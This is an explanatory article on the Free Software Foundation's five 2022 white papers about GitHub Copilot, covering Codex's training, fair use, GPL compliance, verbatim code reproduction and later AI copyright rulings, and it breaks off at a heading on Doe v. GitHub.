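# The Free Software Foundation's 2022 White Papers on GitHub Copilot

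## The five papers and the copyright rules they rely on

The Free Software Foundation's white papers on GitHub Copilot are five short essays about a program that learned to write code from other people's code. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) is a US charity that campaigns for free software, meaning software that its users may run, study, change and share. It also publishes the GNU licences, which many free programs use. It commissioned the essays in July 2021, a month after GitHub announced Copilot, and published them on 24 February 2022. Of the seven authors, two think that Copilot probably does not infringe copyright, one thinks that it does, one thinks that only a court can say, and three write mostly about other subjects.

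### What Copilot was in 2021

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Microsoft bought it in 2018 for $7.5 billion, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. Each project has a "repository", which its owner can make private or public.

GitHub's launch post of 29 June 2021, *Introducing GitHub Copilot*, offered a limited number of places in a "technical preview" (GitHub, 2021). Copilot ran inside the programmer's editor. It used the code and comments already on the screen to suggest what might come next, from one line to a whole function, and the programmer could keep, edit or ignore the suggestion. GitHub (2023) dates the general release to June 2022, so the FSF's papers are all about a test version.

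The suggestions came from Codex, a language model made by the company OpenAI. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe how OpenAI built it. In May 2020 OpenAI collected 179 gigabytes of files in the programming language Python from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. It threw out files that a machine had probably generated, along with some other oddities, and kept 159 gigabytes. It then took models from its existing GPT family, which had learned from ordinary text, and trained them further on the code. (Starting from a model that already knew English turned out not to make the result any better. It only made training quicker.)

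During training, the model receives a stretch of a file and assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) that could come next. Stochastic gradient descent then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. OpenAI trained on 100 billion tokens, and the largest Codex model in the study had 12 billion parameters. Once trained, the model writes code by predicting one token after another. It does not look anything up in the original files, although it can still reproduce some passages that appeared often enough in its training data. The largest model solved 28.8% of 164 small programming problems on the first attempt, which was impressive in 2021.

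These figures describe OpenAI's research model. Copilot ran on what Chen and colleagues call a "distinct production version", and much less is publicly known about its training data. *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (GitHub, 2021) describes the data as "billions of lines of public code". An archived GitHub FAQ from December 2022 adds that the data also included ordinary text and that public repositories were only one source of code. Bradley Kuhn, who wrote one of the five papers, reports that GitHub refused to release even a list of the repositories.

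"Public" in these descriptions means that anyone can read the code, not that the owners gave up their copyright. Much of the code certainly came with conditions. GitHub's own study found that the text of the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known of the FSF's licences, appeared more than 700,000 times during training.

### The FSF's call for papers

Robertson (2021) announced the call for the FSF on 28 July 2021, in *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot*. He began by saying that the foundation had already judged Copilot "unacceptable and unjust", for two reasons. Copilot required its users to run nonfree software, either Microsoft's editor Visual Studio or parts of Visual Studio Code, and it was "Service as a Software Substitute". Richard Stallman, the FSF's founder, defines that term in *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* as using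 someone else's service in place of running your own copy of a program. He objects to this because users can control a free program that someone else wrote but can never control a service that someone else runs.

Neither ground depends on copyright, so the FSF would have condemned Copilot even if every programmer on GitHub had given permission for their code to be used. The first ground had weakened by December 2022, when GitHub offered Copilot for Neovim, a free editor. The second still applied because the model ran on someone else's server.

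What Robertson left open was mostly law. He listed nine questions of particular interest:

1. Does training on public repositories infringe copyright, or is it fair use?
2. How likely is Copilot's output to give rise to legal claims over GPL-covered works?
3. How can developers protect their own code against such violations?
4. Can developers who use Copilot comply with licences like the GPL?
5. Does Copilot infringe the AGPL (a GNU licence that also deals with software offered over a network) if it learns from AGPL-covered code?
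6. How would a copyright holder discover a violation that Copilot had caused?
7. Is a trained model a compiled version of its training data, or something more like source code that users can modify by training it further?
8. Is the model itself under copyright, and if so, who owns it?
9. Should groups like the FSF argue for changes in copyright law?

Robertson wrote that activists also worried that, even if everything turned out to be legal, it might be unfair for a proprietary software company to build a service on the work of free software programmers.

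The FSF offered $500 for each paper it published. Authors had less than four weeks, until 23 August, to submit papers of up to 3,000 words. They had to remove anything that identified them, so that the reviewers wouldn't know who had written each paper. The FSF preferred papers for the free software community but would consider ones for lawyers. Partly because of these terms, the papers are short and were written quickly, and they should not be read as full legal opinions.

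The FSF received twenty-two papers and chose five, which Topham (2022) announced in *Publication of the FSF-funded white papers on questions around Copilot*. Topham wrote that the FSF chose these papers because they advanced the discussion clearly, and that it might or might not agree with their contents. The FSF did not rank or summarise them. It was still developing its own position, and it invited readers to discuss the matter on a mailing list and in two online chats that March, one of them with the philosopher Robert Seddon. At least one author published his rejected paper himself.

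### The authors and their theses

*Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, by John Rothchild and Daniel Rothchild, is the most conventional legal analysis of the five papers. John Rothchild teaches law, including copyright, at Wayne State University. Daniel Rothchild was a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who worked with the same broad type of model that Copilot uses. They conclude that neither GitHub nor the developers who use Copilot are likely to be infringing copyright, chiefly because the copying is probably fair use. They add that this does not clear GitHub of wrongdoing in any wider sense.

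Stuart Fitzpatrick, then a doctoral candidate in computing at Western Sydney University, reaches the opposite verdict in *On the Nature of AI Code Copilots*. He is mainly interested in the seventh question on the FSF's list. He finds that a trained model is closer to source code than to a compiled program, and that Copilot infringes when it returns training code word for word.

Bradley Kuhn is a policy fellow at Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a separate US charity that enforces copyleft licenses, which let anyone change and share a work if the versions they pass on carry the same freedoms. In *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?*, Kuhn argues that only a court can settle whether Copilot infringes copyright, and that copyleft activists should concede nothing in the meantime. He wrote most of the essay in the summer of 2021 for the FSF's deadline, but first published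 it on SFC's site on 3 February 2022, three weeks before the FSF did (Kuhn 2022). The FSF's version has a new preamble and mentions a committee of experts that SFC had set up by then.

The other two papers argue on grounds other than infringement. In *Copilot, Copying, Commons, Community, Culture*, Seddon, a moral philosopher and honorary fellow at Durham University, compares programmers' complaints about Copilot with those of Indigenous peoples whose traditional knowledge companies have turned into products. He sees a real likeness but warns that a new collective right over shared code could end up restricting access to the public domain. In *Interpreting docstrings without using common sense* (2021), Abramson, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, and Emami, a computer scientist at Brock University, object on scientific grounds. They argue that OpenAI's closed models make research worse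 and that smaller free models do better on tests of common sense.

The five papers cover the nine questions unevenly. They give a lot of attention to training and output, but none works out who would own the copyright in the model. They mention the AGPL only in passing and offer very little on how programmers could detect that Copilot had reused their code.

### What a copyright owner controls

Nearly all of the legal argument in the papers concerns US law, under which programmers automatically have a copyright in original code they write from the moment they save the file. Rothchild and Rothchild point out that the people who upload code to GitHub generally own it.

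*17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* lists the rights that belong to a copyright owner. The three that matter most for Copilot are the rights to reproduce the work, to prepare derivative works based on it, and to distribute copies to the public. A derivative work is a new work based on an older one, such as a film based on a novel or version 2 of a program based on version 1. Making one without permission from the older work's copyright owner is normally an infringement, even if the new author has added a great deal.

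Copyright protects expression but not ideas, so anyone may read a sorting routine, understand the method and write their own. But infringement does not require word-for-word copying. Copying the plot of a novel can infringe even if the two books have no sentence in common, so a court has to decide where protection begins between the general method and the exact text.

### Fair use

A person who has used protected expression without permission may still have a defence in fair use, which is in section 107 of the same statute. The text on govinfo, the US government's site for official documents, gives teaching, research and news reporting among its examples and then tells courts to consider four factors:

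- **The purpose and character of the use.** Courts ask whether the use is commercial and, with more weight, whether it is "transformative". The Supreme Court's test, which Rothchild and Rothchild quote from a 1994 case, is whether the use merely replaces the original or adds "something new, with a further purpose or different character".
- **The nature of the copyrighted work.** This factor often counts for little, but it has mattered in several cases about software, where the work exists to make a machine do something.
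- **The amount used.** Less is safer. Courts have nonetheless allowed people to copy entire works where the purpose required it.
- **The effect on the market.** Here the question is whether the use costs the owner money, above all by serving as a substitute for the original.

There is no formula for combining these four factors. The factors that a court considers "shall include" them, so it may also consider others, and Rothchild and Rothchild concede that the outcome is often hard to predict. Kuhn stresses that fair use is an affirmative defence, so when the owner sues for infringement, the defendant has to show that the use was fair.

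### What the GPL asks of people who distribute code

A licence is permission with conditions. The GPL lets anyone run a program and change it privately. Its conditions apply only when someone passes the program on to somebody else, whether for money or for free. That person must keep the copyright and licence notices in place and supply the source code, the human-readable form in which programmers write. If they have built GPL-covered code into a larger work, they must license the whole work under the GPL.

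Companies worry most about the duty to license the whole work. Some copyleft licences, such as the Mozilla Public License, cover only the files from the original project, while the GPL covers the broader work that includes the code. DeVault (2021) drew this contrast in *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?* within days of Copilot's launch. A firm that copies one substantial GPL-covered routine into a commercial product and ships it cannot lawfully keep the rest of the source secret. The duty to keep notices is far more common. As the legal scholars Emanuilov and Margoni note, many open source licences with almost no other conditions still require attribution and the licence notice. Copilot's suggestions in 2021 came with neither, so a developer who wanted to comply would usually not have known that a licence applied.

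Copyleft depends on copyright. The second version of the GPL covers any "work based on the Program", and the third refers to copying or adapting "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". If a use is fair, or takes only ideas, the user needs no permission and the GPL's conditions don't apply. This is why the papers that focus most on copyleft discuss fair use at such length.

### Four places where copying may occur

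Code may be copied at four points as it passes through Copilot. The first is the training set, when a company gathers the files and feeds them to the model. The second is the model itself, if its billions of numbers amount to a copy of the code or a derivative work. The third is the output, if a suggestion repeats somebody's code. The fourth is the user's program, once a developer accepts that suggestion. The GPL's conditions also start to apply at this point if the developer distributes the program.

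The people responsible are not the same at each point, and neither are the fair use arguments. A court could well excuse the copying of 54 million repositories for training and still hold a developer liable for forty lines in a finished product. The three papers that deal with infringement do not all stop at every point:

| | Training set | Model | Output | User's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothchild and Rothchild | Probably fair use | No separate view | Probably fair use, or too little copying to matter | Probably not infringing |
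| Fitzpatrick | Not separated from output | Closer to source code than to a compiled program | Infringes when it repeats training code | Not discussed |
| Kuhn | Unsettled; the companies must prove fair use | Probably a "work based on" its inputs | Can include GPL-covered code | The user bears the risk and should avoid Copilot |

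## Whether training on public code was permitted

Training a model on code requires copying it, and copying is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. GitHub and OpenAI therefore needed either permission or a defence. Rothchild and Rothchild consider whether fair use provides a defence and whether permission came from GitHub's Terms of Service, which users accept before uploading anything. Fitzpatrick discusses both questions, while Kuhn discusses only fair use.

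### What GitHub's users agreed to

Under GitHub's 2021 terms, users gave it the right to "store, archive, parse, and display" their content and make incidental copies, as needed to provide "the Service". GitHub could also copy code to its database, "show it to you and other users", and index it "or otherwise analyze it on our servers". Rothchild and Rothchild point out that "the Service" means everything GitHub provides, including Copilot. On that reading, the terms appear to permit nearly everything Copilot does, since training is a kind of analysis on a server and a suggestion that repeats someone's code shows it to another user.

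They don't put much weight on this reading, though. Before Copilot, people probably took "analyze" to mean the routine processing that lets a website search code, find definitions and merge changes. They would have taken "show" to mean displaying a repository to someone who had gone to look at it, not giving unattributed snippets to strangers. A court might decide that Copilot was a new technological use that nobody had in mind. In such cases, some courts allow only uses within the unambiguous core of the wording, while others allow any use the wording could reasonably cover.

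The Rothchilds cite Bartsch v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, a 1968 appeal over whether a 1930 grant of film rights in a musical play let the studio show the film on television. The studio won, partly because the judges thought that a seller who wanted an exception should have asked for one. GitHub's users cannot ask for exceptions to its standard terms, so the case helps GitHub less than its result suggests. The terms also do not expressly allow GitHub to make derivative works, and if a court decided that Copilot's output was derivative, it would have little case law to guide it.

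Fitzpatrick quotes a part of GitHub's terms that the Rothchilds leave out. It gives GitHub no right to sell users' content or to "distribute or use Your Content outside of our provision of the Service". He argues that Copilot is a commercial add-on for code editors that shares little with the GitHub website except the branding and perhaps some of the staff, so returning users' code through it goes beyond what most people would think reasonable. He says he isn't qualified to judge the legal question. But if "the Service" covers everything GitHub offers, it includes Copilot, and the second restriction doesn't support his argument. The ban on selling would still apply, although selling subscriptions to a tool that occasionally repeats a passage is not obviously selling that passage. Because his complaint is about Copilot's output, a court could accept all of it and still find that users had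 agreed to the training.

Two other problems seem more serious. The first, which neither paper raises, is that users gave their permission to GitHub, while a separate company, OpenAI, made Codex. The second is that many developers who avoid GitHub have their work "mirrored there by others", as Robertson mentions in the FSF's call for papers. Someone who uploads another person's GPL-covered program can pass on the GPL's permissions but can't give GitHub wider ones, and neither can one contributor who uploads a project that fifty people wrote. The Rothchilds assume that users generally own what they upload. That is probably right for most repositories but wrong for many of the large free programs that people copy most, so the terms can't cover the whole training set.

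The GPL itself might fill part of this gap, though none of these three papers considers the possibility. Its conditions apply only when someone passes a program on, so a company that copies GPL-covered code onto its own machines and keeps it there has arguably done only what the licence allows. The conditions would then begin to matter with the model and its output. This argument would not apply to public code that carries no licence, but it could cover a lot of the training set. Kuhn takes the 700,000 appearances of the GPL's text that GitHub reported as effective confirmation that the set included copyleft code. The figure counts copies of the licence rather than programs, and one project can contain several copies, but he is almost certainly right.

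### The fair use argument, factor by factor

Whether GitHub was allowed to train on code that no permission covers depends on fair use. Rothchild and Rothchild think that each of the four fair use factors either favours GitHub or could favour it.

The Rothchilds' strongest step is their first, which applies the test of transformative use from Campbell v. Acuff-Rose, the 1994 Supreme Court case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". A programmer writes a routine to sort a list, while GitHub uses the routine to teach a model how to write code from a description. Their nearest precedent is A.V. v. iParadigms (2009), about a company that kept students' papers in a database and compared later submissions with them to detect plagiarism. The students had written the papers to express something, and the appeals court found the company's use highly transformative. The Rothchilds expect GitHub's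 new purpose to outweigh its commercial motive in the same way.

The comparison with a plagiarism database fails on the point programmers care about most, because the database never wrote essays, while Copilot writes code for people who might otherwise have used the original. Whether GitHub's purpose is new depends on how broadly a judge describes it. If GitHub uses a sorting routine to train a model, a judge could describe the purpose as teaching the model, which is new, or as giving programmers a way to sort a list, which is what the routine was already for.

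The Rothchilds' argument about the nature of the work relies on two software cases. In Google v. Oracle (2021), Google had copied the declaring code of the Java API, roughly the names programmers use to call ready-made functions, so that people who knew Java could write Android apps. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), a games company had copied code from a Sega cartridge to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Both companies won, and the Rothchilds infer that courts tend to favor copying that leads to new software. But Google wrote its own working code behind those names, and Accolade sold its own games. Public repositories contain mostly working code, which Google did not copy from Java.

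GitHub presumably copied whole repositories, which would normally count against it under the third factor. The Rothchilds answer that the purpose required it. Research had shown that language models keep improving with more data, up to at least the amount of all the public code on GitHub. This is good evidence that more code was useful, but it doesn't show that GitHub needed code from people who hadn't agreed. The Rothchilds don't estimate how much worse a model trained without that code would have been.

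The fourth factor is harm to the market. The Rothchilds argue that a program that writes new code doesn't replace one that sorts or calculates. They also address lost licence fees. An owner can always say he would have charged for the use, but he had a right to a fee only if the use was unfair, so using the lost fee to show unfairness is circular. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), an appeals court tried to avoid this problem by counting only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". The Rothchilds suggest that no market existed for contributing code to a training set and that none was likely to be feasible.

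This factor is awkward for copyleft programmers because it measures lost revenue, and most of them charge nothing. They want other people to share their changes in return for the code, and lost revenue hardly reflects the harm if that stops happening. The exceptions are firms that sell a commercial licence to customers who don't want to comply with the GPL, since these firms could point to an actual price.

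### Kuhn's case for making GitHub prove it

Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, had said publicly that training on public data "is fair use". Kuhn reports that Software Freedom Conservancy asked Friedman and other representatives of GitHub and Microsoft for legal references in June 2021 and got none. Kuhn argues that because the companies would have to prove fair use in court, copyleft activists have no duty to explain why the defense fails and should keep their counter-arguments to themselves until then. He is right about the burden of proof, but his advice is riskier as a plan for winning a lawsuit, because a defendant who offers some evidence will usually win against a copyright owner who offers none.

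Kuhn also denies that precedent settles the question. The only US case to "look near this question", he writes, was Authors Guild v. Google (2015), in which an appeals court allowed Google to scan entire books so that people could search them and see short extracts. The equivalent for code would be a search engine that leads programmers to a suitable repository, where they could read the licence and comply with it, whereas Copilot gives them code without the repository. This is a real difference, and the decision also doesn't bind all US courts.

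Kuhn goes too far in saying that the list of relevant cases "begins and ends" there. The plagiarism company and Accolade had both copied complete works as an intermediate step, though neither was training a model. In 2020, a year before he wrote, Thomson Reuters had also sued the legal research company ROSS Intelligence over training itself, but no court had yet ruled on fair use in that case.

In his best-known argument, Kuhn asks why Microsoft didn't train Copilot on its own large proprietary programs, such as Office, if training on other people's code raises no licensing concerns. Microsoft and GitHub promised him an answer but never sent one. The question is embarrassing, but it proves little about copyright, because Microsoft owns Office and would need no defence for copying it. The obvious reason to leave Office out is secrecy, since a model that repeated even a little of its code could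 reveal something outsiders had never seen, which isn't a risk with public code. The question does make it harder for Microsoft to tell other owners that they have no reason to mind if a model repeats a little of their code.

He also argues that GitHub would have had no reason to raise fair use unless it expected someone to show that the model is a "work based on" its training data. This doesn't follow, because training involves copying files whether or not the finished model counts as a copy, so GitHub needed a defence for that copying anyway. Defendants also routinely argue in the alternative. In Google v. Oracle, the Supreme Court only assumed that Oracle's declaring code was protected by copyright, then found for Google on fair use.

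### Fitzpatrick on commercial purpose

Fitzpatrick rejects fair use solely because GitHub meant Copilot to be a commercial product from the start. He writes that most people who work on machine learning are doing research, which fair use or fair dealing (the narrower rule in countries such as Australia) normally protects. He concludes that Copilot's commercial nature almost certainly makes it infringing, "if this factor alone is considered".

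A US court can't decide fair use on commercial purpose alone. The rap group in Campbell was selling records, and the Supreme Court refused to treat that as decisive. More recently the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a company publishing technical standards that had become law would probably succeed with a fair use defense, and Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* describes that use as partly commercial. Fitzpatrick drops his qualification by the end of the paper, where he says that returning training code word for word is not fair use. To support that, he would need the other three fair use factors, which he doesn't discuss. Even then his conclusion would apply only to the suggestions that repeat existing code, about 0.1% by GitHub's count, and not to the training.

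### What courts have held since

In May 2023, the Supreme Court changed how courts apply the first fair use factor in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith. Warhol had based portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and in 2016 his foundation licensed one of them for a magazine cover. The Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith because both pictures were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince and the foundation's licence was commercial. A new meaning or message was not enough to outweigh this. The Rothchilds' argument mostly still holds, because it relies on a new purpose, not a new message. But a judge now has to weigh GitHub's commercial motive against how different its purpose is, so Fitzpatrick's point is stronger than when he made it.

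Two federal judges in California applied these rules to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Chhabria (2025) called Meta's training on books highly transformative and ruled for Meta. Both judges accepted the copying of entire books. These decisions are the closest to the Rothchilds' argument, and they support its first and third steps.

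The judges disagreed about the authors' complaint that models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup thought this no different from complaining that schools teach children to write. Chhabria thought that such a flood could do real harm even if no new book copied an old one, and that this "market dilution" would often defeat fair use. Although the burden of proving fair use was on Meta throughout, it won because the authors had produced too little evidence of dilution. Kadrey therefore shows the risk of following Kuhn's advice to keep the counter-arguments in reserve.

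Neither Chhabria nor Alsup counted lost licence fees as harm. Chhabria, like the Rothchilds, found the argument circular. Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the trial judge in the ROSS case took the opposite view and held that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough". The Rothchilds' doubt that such a market could exist now looks wrong, at least for text, since AI companies pay some publishers to train on it.

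The two judges also disagreed about pirated books. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) explains that Alsup treated training, scanning printed books and keeping a library of pirated copies as three separate uses, and declined to find that keeping the library was fair use. Chhabria analysed Meta's downloading and training together, because the ultimate purpose of all the downloads was training. This disagreement matters less for Copilot, because the GitHub code it used was public, but it could still matter for repositories uploaded in breach of the owner's licence.

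The first appeals court to rule on AI training reached the opposite result. ROSS built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit that using the headnotes this way was not fair use. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative, since it wrote nothing new.

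Her reasoning may still apply more widely. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), ROSS argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, which it used only for training. The court instead considered the purpose of the finished product. Because Westlaw and ROSS both helped people find relevant law, it found the use "minimally transformative, at best". The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", and found that Sega and Google v. Oracle did not apply because ROSS could have written its questions from the ten million free court opinions it had.

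| Factor | Rothchild and Rothchild on Copilot | Bartz and Kadrey, on training | ROSS, on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours GitHub | Favoured the AI companies | Favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | May favour GitHub | Favoured the authors | Slightly favoured ROSS |
| Amount copied | Favours GitHub | Favoured the AI companies | Favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Market harm | May favour GitHub | Favoured the AI companies | Favoured Thomson Reuters |

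On the second factor, the judges mainly asked how creative or factual the copied works were. Code is more functional than a novel, so GitHub could well win this factor, though not for the reason the Rothchilds gave.

The ROSS decision could help either side in a dispute over Copilot. A judge who looks beyond the training to the product will see that Copilot gives programmers working code, as many public repositories do. But ROSS advertised itself as a replacement for one particular product, whereas Copilot drew on millions of repositories without aiming to replace any of them. The remark about ease also makes Kuhn's question about Office legally relevant, though he didn't claim that it was. If Microsoft could have trained a good model on code that it owned or had licensed, GitHub would find it harder to argue that it needed everyone else's. The courts have not followed Kuhn's distinction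 between search and authorship, since ROSS lost over a search tool and Anthropic and Meta won on training for models that write.

None of these rulings is final. Mondaq's *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review* reports that Alsup turned down Anthropic's request for an early appeal, and Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. In June 2026 the Kadrey plaintiffs asked to appeal part of their defeat, the ruling on downloads from pirate libraries, but not the ruling on market dilution, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports that on 8 July Chhabria told them to wait until the issue could be appealed along with other cases in a "tidy package". OpenAI, which trained Codex, is still arguing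 fair use before a New York court. Esfandiari (2026), in *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training*, counted 20 filings there that urge a ruling in favour of training. These disputes are all about prose, and the programmers who sued over Copilot in Doe v. GitHub chose not to claim that the training infringed their copyright.

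## Whether the model and its output copy the code, and who is liable

A ruling that GitHub could lawfully copy code for training would not settle whether the model or its suggestions copy that code, or whether a programmer who accepts a suggestion is liable for it.

### The model

A compiler translates source code into an executable file that a machine can run. If a trained model is a compiled form of GPL-covered code, the GPL's conditions apply to anyone who distributes it. Fitzpatrick uses two analogies to argue that a model is closer to source code. A compiler can turn grep, a text-searching program, into different files for two kinds of processor, and both files are still grep. Similarly, he writes, people who work on machine learning still regard Copilot as GPT-3 after its further training on code. He also points out that changing the training data produces a slightly different model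 without changing the learning algorithm, just as changing source code produces a slightly different executable without changing the compiler.

Neither analogy supports his conclusion. The two versions of grep are both executables, so the first analogy shows only that a program keeps its identity when someone compiles it. The second suggests the opposite of his conclusion, because it compares the training data to source code and the learning algorithm to a compiler, which makes the model equivalent to the executable.

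The GPL defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", a test Fitzpatrick doesn't use. Someone who wants a model to handle a new programming language will normally train the existing parameters further, since starting again is very expensive, so the parameters are the preferred form for that change. But someone who wants to remove one author's code from the model can't just delete it from the parameters, and would probably need the training data and a new training run. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which approves open source licences, decided that the preferred form of an AI system includes the parameters, the training code and detailed information about the data, which would make a model alone only part of its own source.

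For copyright, the label matters less than Fitzpatrick implies, because US law protects a program in either form. It also would have mattered little under the GPL in 2021, since GitHub kept the model on its own servers and did not distribute it. The AGPL, however, requires anyone who modifies a covered program and lets people use it over a network to offer those people the source. If Copilot's model counted as a modified version of AGPL-covered code, GitHub arguably owed every user the model's source.

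That depends on whether the model is a "work based on" its training data, and Kuhn argues that it probably is. GitHub and Microsoft privately told his employer, SFC, that the model contained no copies. Kuhn accepts that outsiders cannot settle the point without examining the model, and he expects GitHub to produce it only if forced to.

His claim is too broad, though, because it treats all the training data alike. A model may have memorised a routine that appears in thousands of repositories but kept nothing recognisable of one that appears once. It would then contain a copy of the first but probably not of the second. In 2023, early in the Kadrey case, Judge Chhabria took a similar view of Meta's models when he dismissed as "nonsensical" the theory that the models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books.

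Two European rulings of November 2025 also depended on what a model retains. In GEMA v. OpenAI, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce from simple prompts. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of photographs because it did not store them. Both were first-instance decisions, open to appeal.

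### The output

Copilot sometimes repeats its training data. Fitzpatrick and Kuhn both cite an example that the programmer Armin Ronacher posted in July 2021. Copilot reproduced a famous routine from the video game Quake III Arena, whose makers had released its code under the GPL, and then suggested a licence without copyleft for it. Kuhn thinks this looks like infringement on its face.

Rothchild and Rothchild think a suggestion that repeats existing code word for word is probably fair use, because the snippets are short and a user who puts one into a different project is unlikely to make the original repository redundant. A court might even find the copying de minimis, meaning too trivial to count.

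The fair use argument is weaker for Copilot's output than for training, because a programmer who accepts a sorting routine from Copilot uses it to sort, just as the original code does. Since the Warhol decision, that shared purpose counts heavily against anyone who copies for commercial reasons. The de minimis argument looks safer if the snippet is short.

The Rothchilds base much of this on GitHub's statement that "about 0.1% of the time" a suggestion may contain verbatim snippets. They note that some of these snippets could be long, and that the figure omits both verbatim copying that GitHub considered unimportant and near-copies, such as a routine in which only the variable names have changed. They concede that these kinds of copying weaken the case for fair use. The 0.1% is also a share of Copilot's suggestions, whereas a court would ask how much of one owner's work Copilot had taken.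 Even a tool that rarely copies could reproduce the most valuable part of someone's program.

If each suggestion has a 0.1% chance of containing a verbatim snippet, and the suggestions are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 suggestions contains a snippet is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In the internal trial that GitHub studied in 2021, Copilot made 453,780 suggestions over 396 "user weeks", an average of more than 1,000 per user per week.

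GitHub's study gives reasons to be cautious about this calculation. The rate of about 0.1% comes from the 473 suggestions flagged by the study's automatic search. After setting aside duplicates and passages that left little room for variation, the researcher found 41 clear cases of copying, about one for every ten weeks of use. Each of those passages appeared in at least ten different files. Copying is therefore concentrated in code that many people had already copied, rather than spread evenly over suggestions as the calculation assumes. A verbatim snippet also does not necessarily infringe, because it may be too short or too conventional for copyright to protect, or its licence may allow the use.

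Later measurements are higher. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 language models by asking them to write functions that already existed in open source projects. Among the best models, between 0.88% and 2.01% of answers were too similar to the existing code to have plausibly been created independently. Asking for functions that already exist probably raises the rate, so the result isn't directly comparable with GitHub's. Most models also failed to give the right licence for the code they had reproduced, and did especially badly with copyleft licences.

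When the output isn't verbatim, the Rothchilds expect a court to find that it takes only ideas. They rely on Computer Associates v. Altai, a 1992 appeal that set the usual method for comparing programs. The court first breaks the older program down into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual lines. It then filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect, including ideas, material in the public domain and anything required for efficiency or compatibility. Finally, it compares what is left with the newer program. Short, functional routines often have little left after filtering, so the Rothchilds are probably right about most suggestions.

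The facts of Altai are less favorable to Copilot. An Altai employee had copied about 30% of one version of its program from a competitor's, and Altai had to pay damages for that version. It won only on a later version, rewritten by programmers who had not seen the copied code. Copilot's model, by contrast, was trained on the code it might reproduce. If it returns a routine from that code with new variable names, the arrangement of the steps may still be the original author's expression. GitHub's figure left out this kind of copying.

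### The developer who accepts a suggestion

Copilot's suggestions in 2021 came without notices, so a programmer who accepted a GPL-covered routine had no practical way to comply with its licence. Ignorance is not a defence to infringement under US law, although it can reduce the damages.

Kuhn complains that GitHub left copyleft compliance "as an exercise for the user". Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, had said that the output "belongs to the operator", but this was not a promise to pay the legal costs of users who were sued. Users had only "serendipity and educated guesses" for working out whether a suggestion belonged to someone else. Companies such as Synopsys sold scanners that search a firm's code for hidden copyleft software, but Kuhn says the free equivalents are in their infancy. He advises anyone who wants to avoid infringing not to use Copilot.

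He also predicts that the danger will grow as Copilot improves, because a tool that is better at offering ready-made solutions is more likely to offer copylefted code. Later research gives this prediction some support, since it has generally found that larger language models memorise more of their training data. But a better model might instead write more original code.

The Rothchilds reach the opposite conclusion in a few sentences. They argue that a developer who pastes in verbatim code has a fair use argument like GitHub's, one who pastes in anything else has taken only ideas, and one who reads a suggestion for inspiration hasn't copied any expression. They are right about the last case, but in the first they overlook that a developer who ships somebody else's routine in a commercial product can't point to a new purpose as GitHub can.

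Still, the practical risk from one snippet is smaller than the phrase "GPL enforcement" may suggest. US courts normally remedy copyright infringement with damages and an order to stop distributing the code, not an order to publish the rest of the program. Version 3 of the GPL also restores a first-time violator's licence if they fix the problem within 30 days of hearing from the copyright owner, which for a short routine may only mean rewriting it.

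Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer, took up this problem in October 2022 when he announced that he was investigating a possible lawsuit. He described Copilot as another way to reach a large body of open source code, and argued that its users might therefore have obligations to authors the tool had hidden from them. At the time, GitHub advised users to take the same precautions with Copilot's output as with any code they hadn't written themselves, including scanning it for other people's intellectual property.

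GitHub then added an optional filter in 2022 that hides a suggestion if it and the surrounding code, about 150 characters together, match public code on GitHub. In 2023 it began testing a feature that lists the repositories containing matching code and their licences. This addresses part of Kuhn's complaint about guesswork, but the feature can't find code outside GitHub's index and can miss a passage that has been changed. If a passage appears in many repositories under different licences, the list doesn't show who had the right to license it.

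In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers with paid subscriptions if they were sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, and to pay any judgment or settlement. The promise applied only if customers had used the built-in safeguards and weren't trying to produce infringing code. For GitHub Copilot, the safeguard was the filter, set to block matches, so a customer who allowed matches to see where they came from and follow the licence could lose the protection. The promise largely addresses Kuhn's point about Friedman for those customers, but it doesn't help programmers whose code still appears without their notices.

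### Doe v. GitHub

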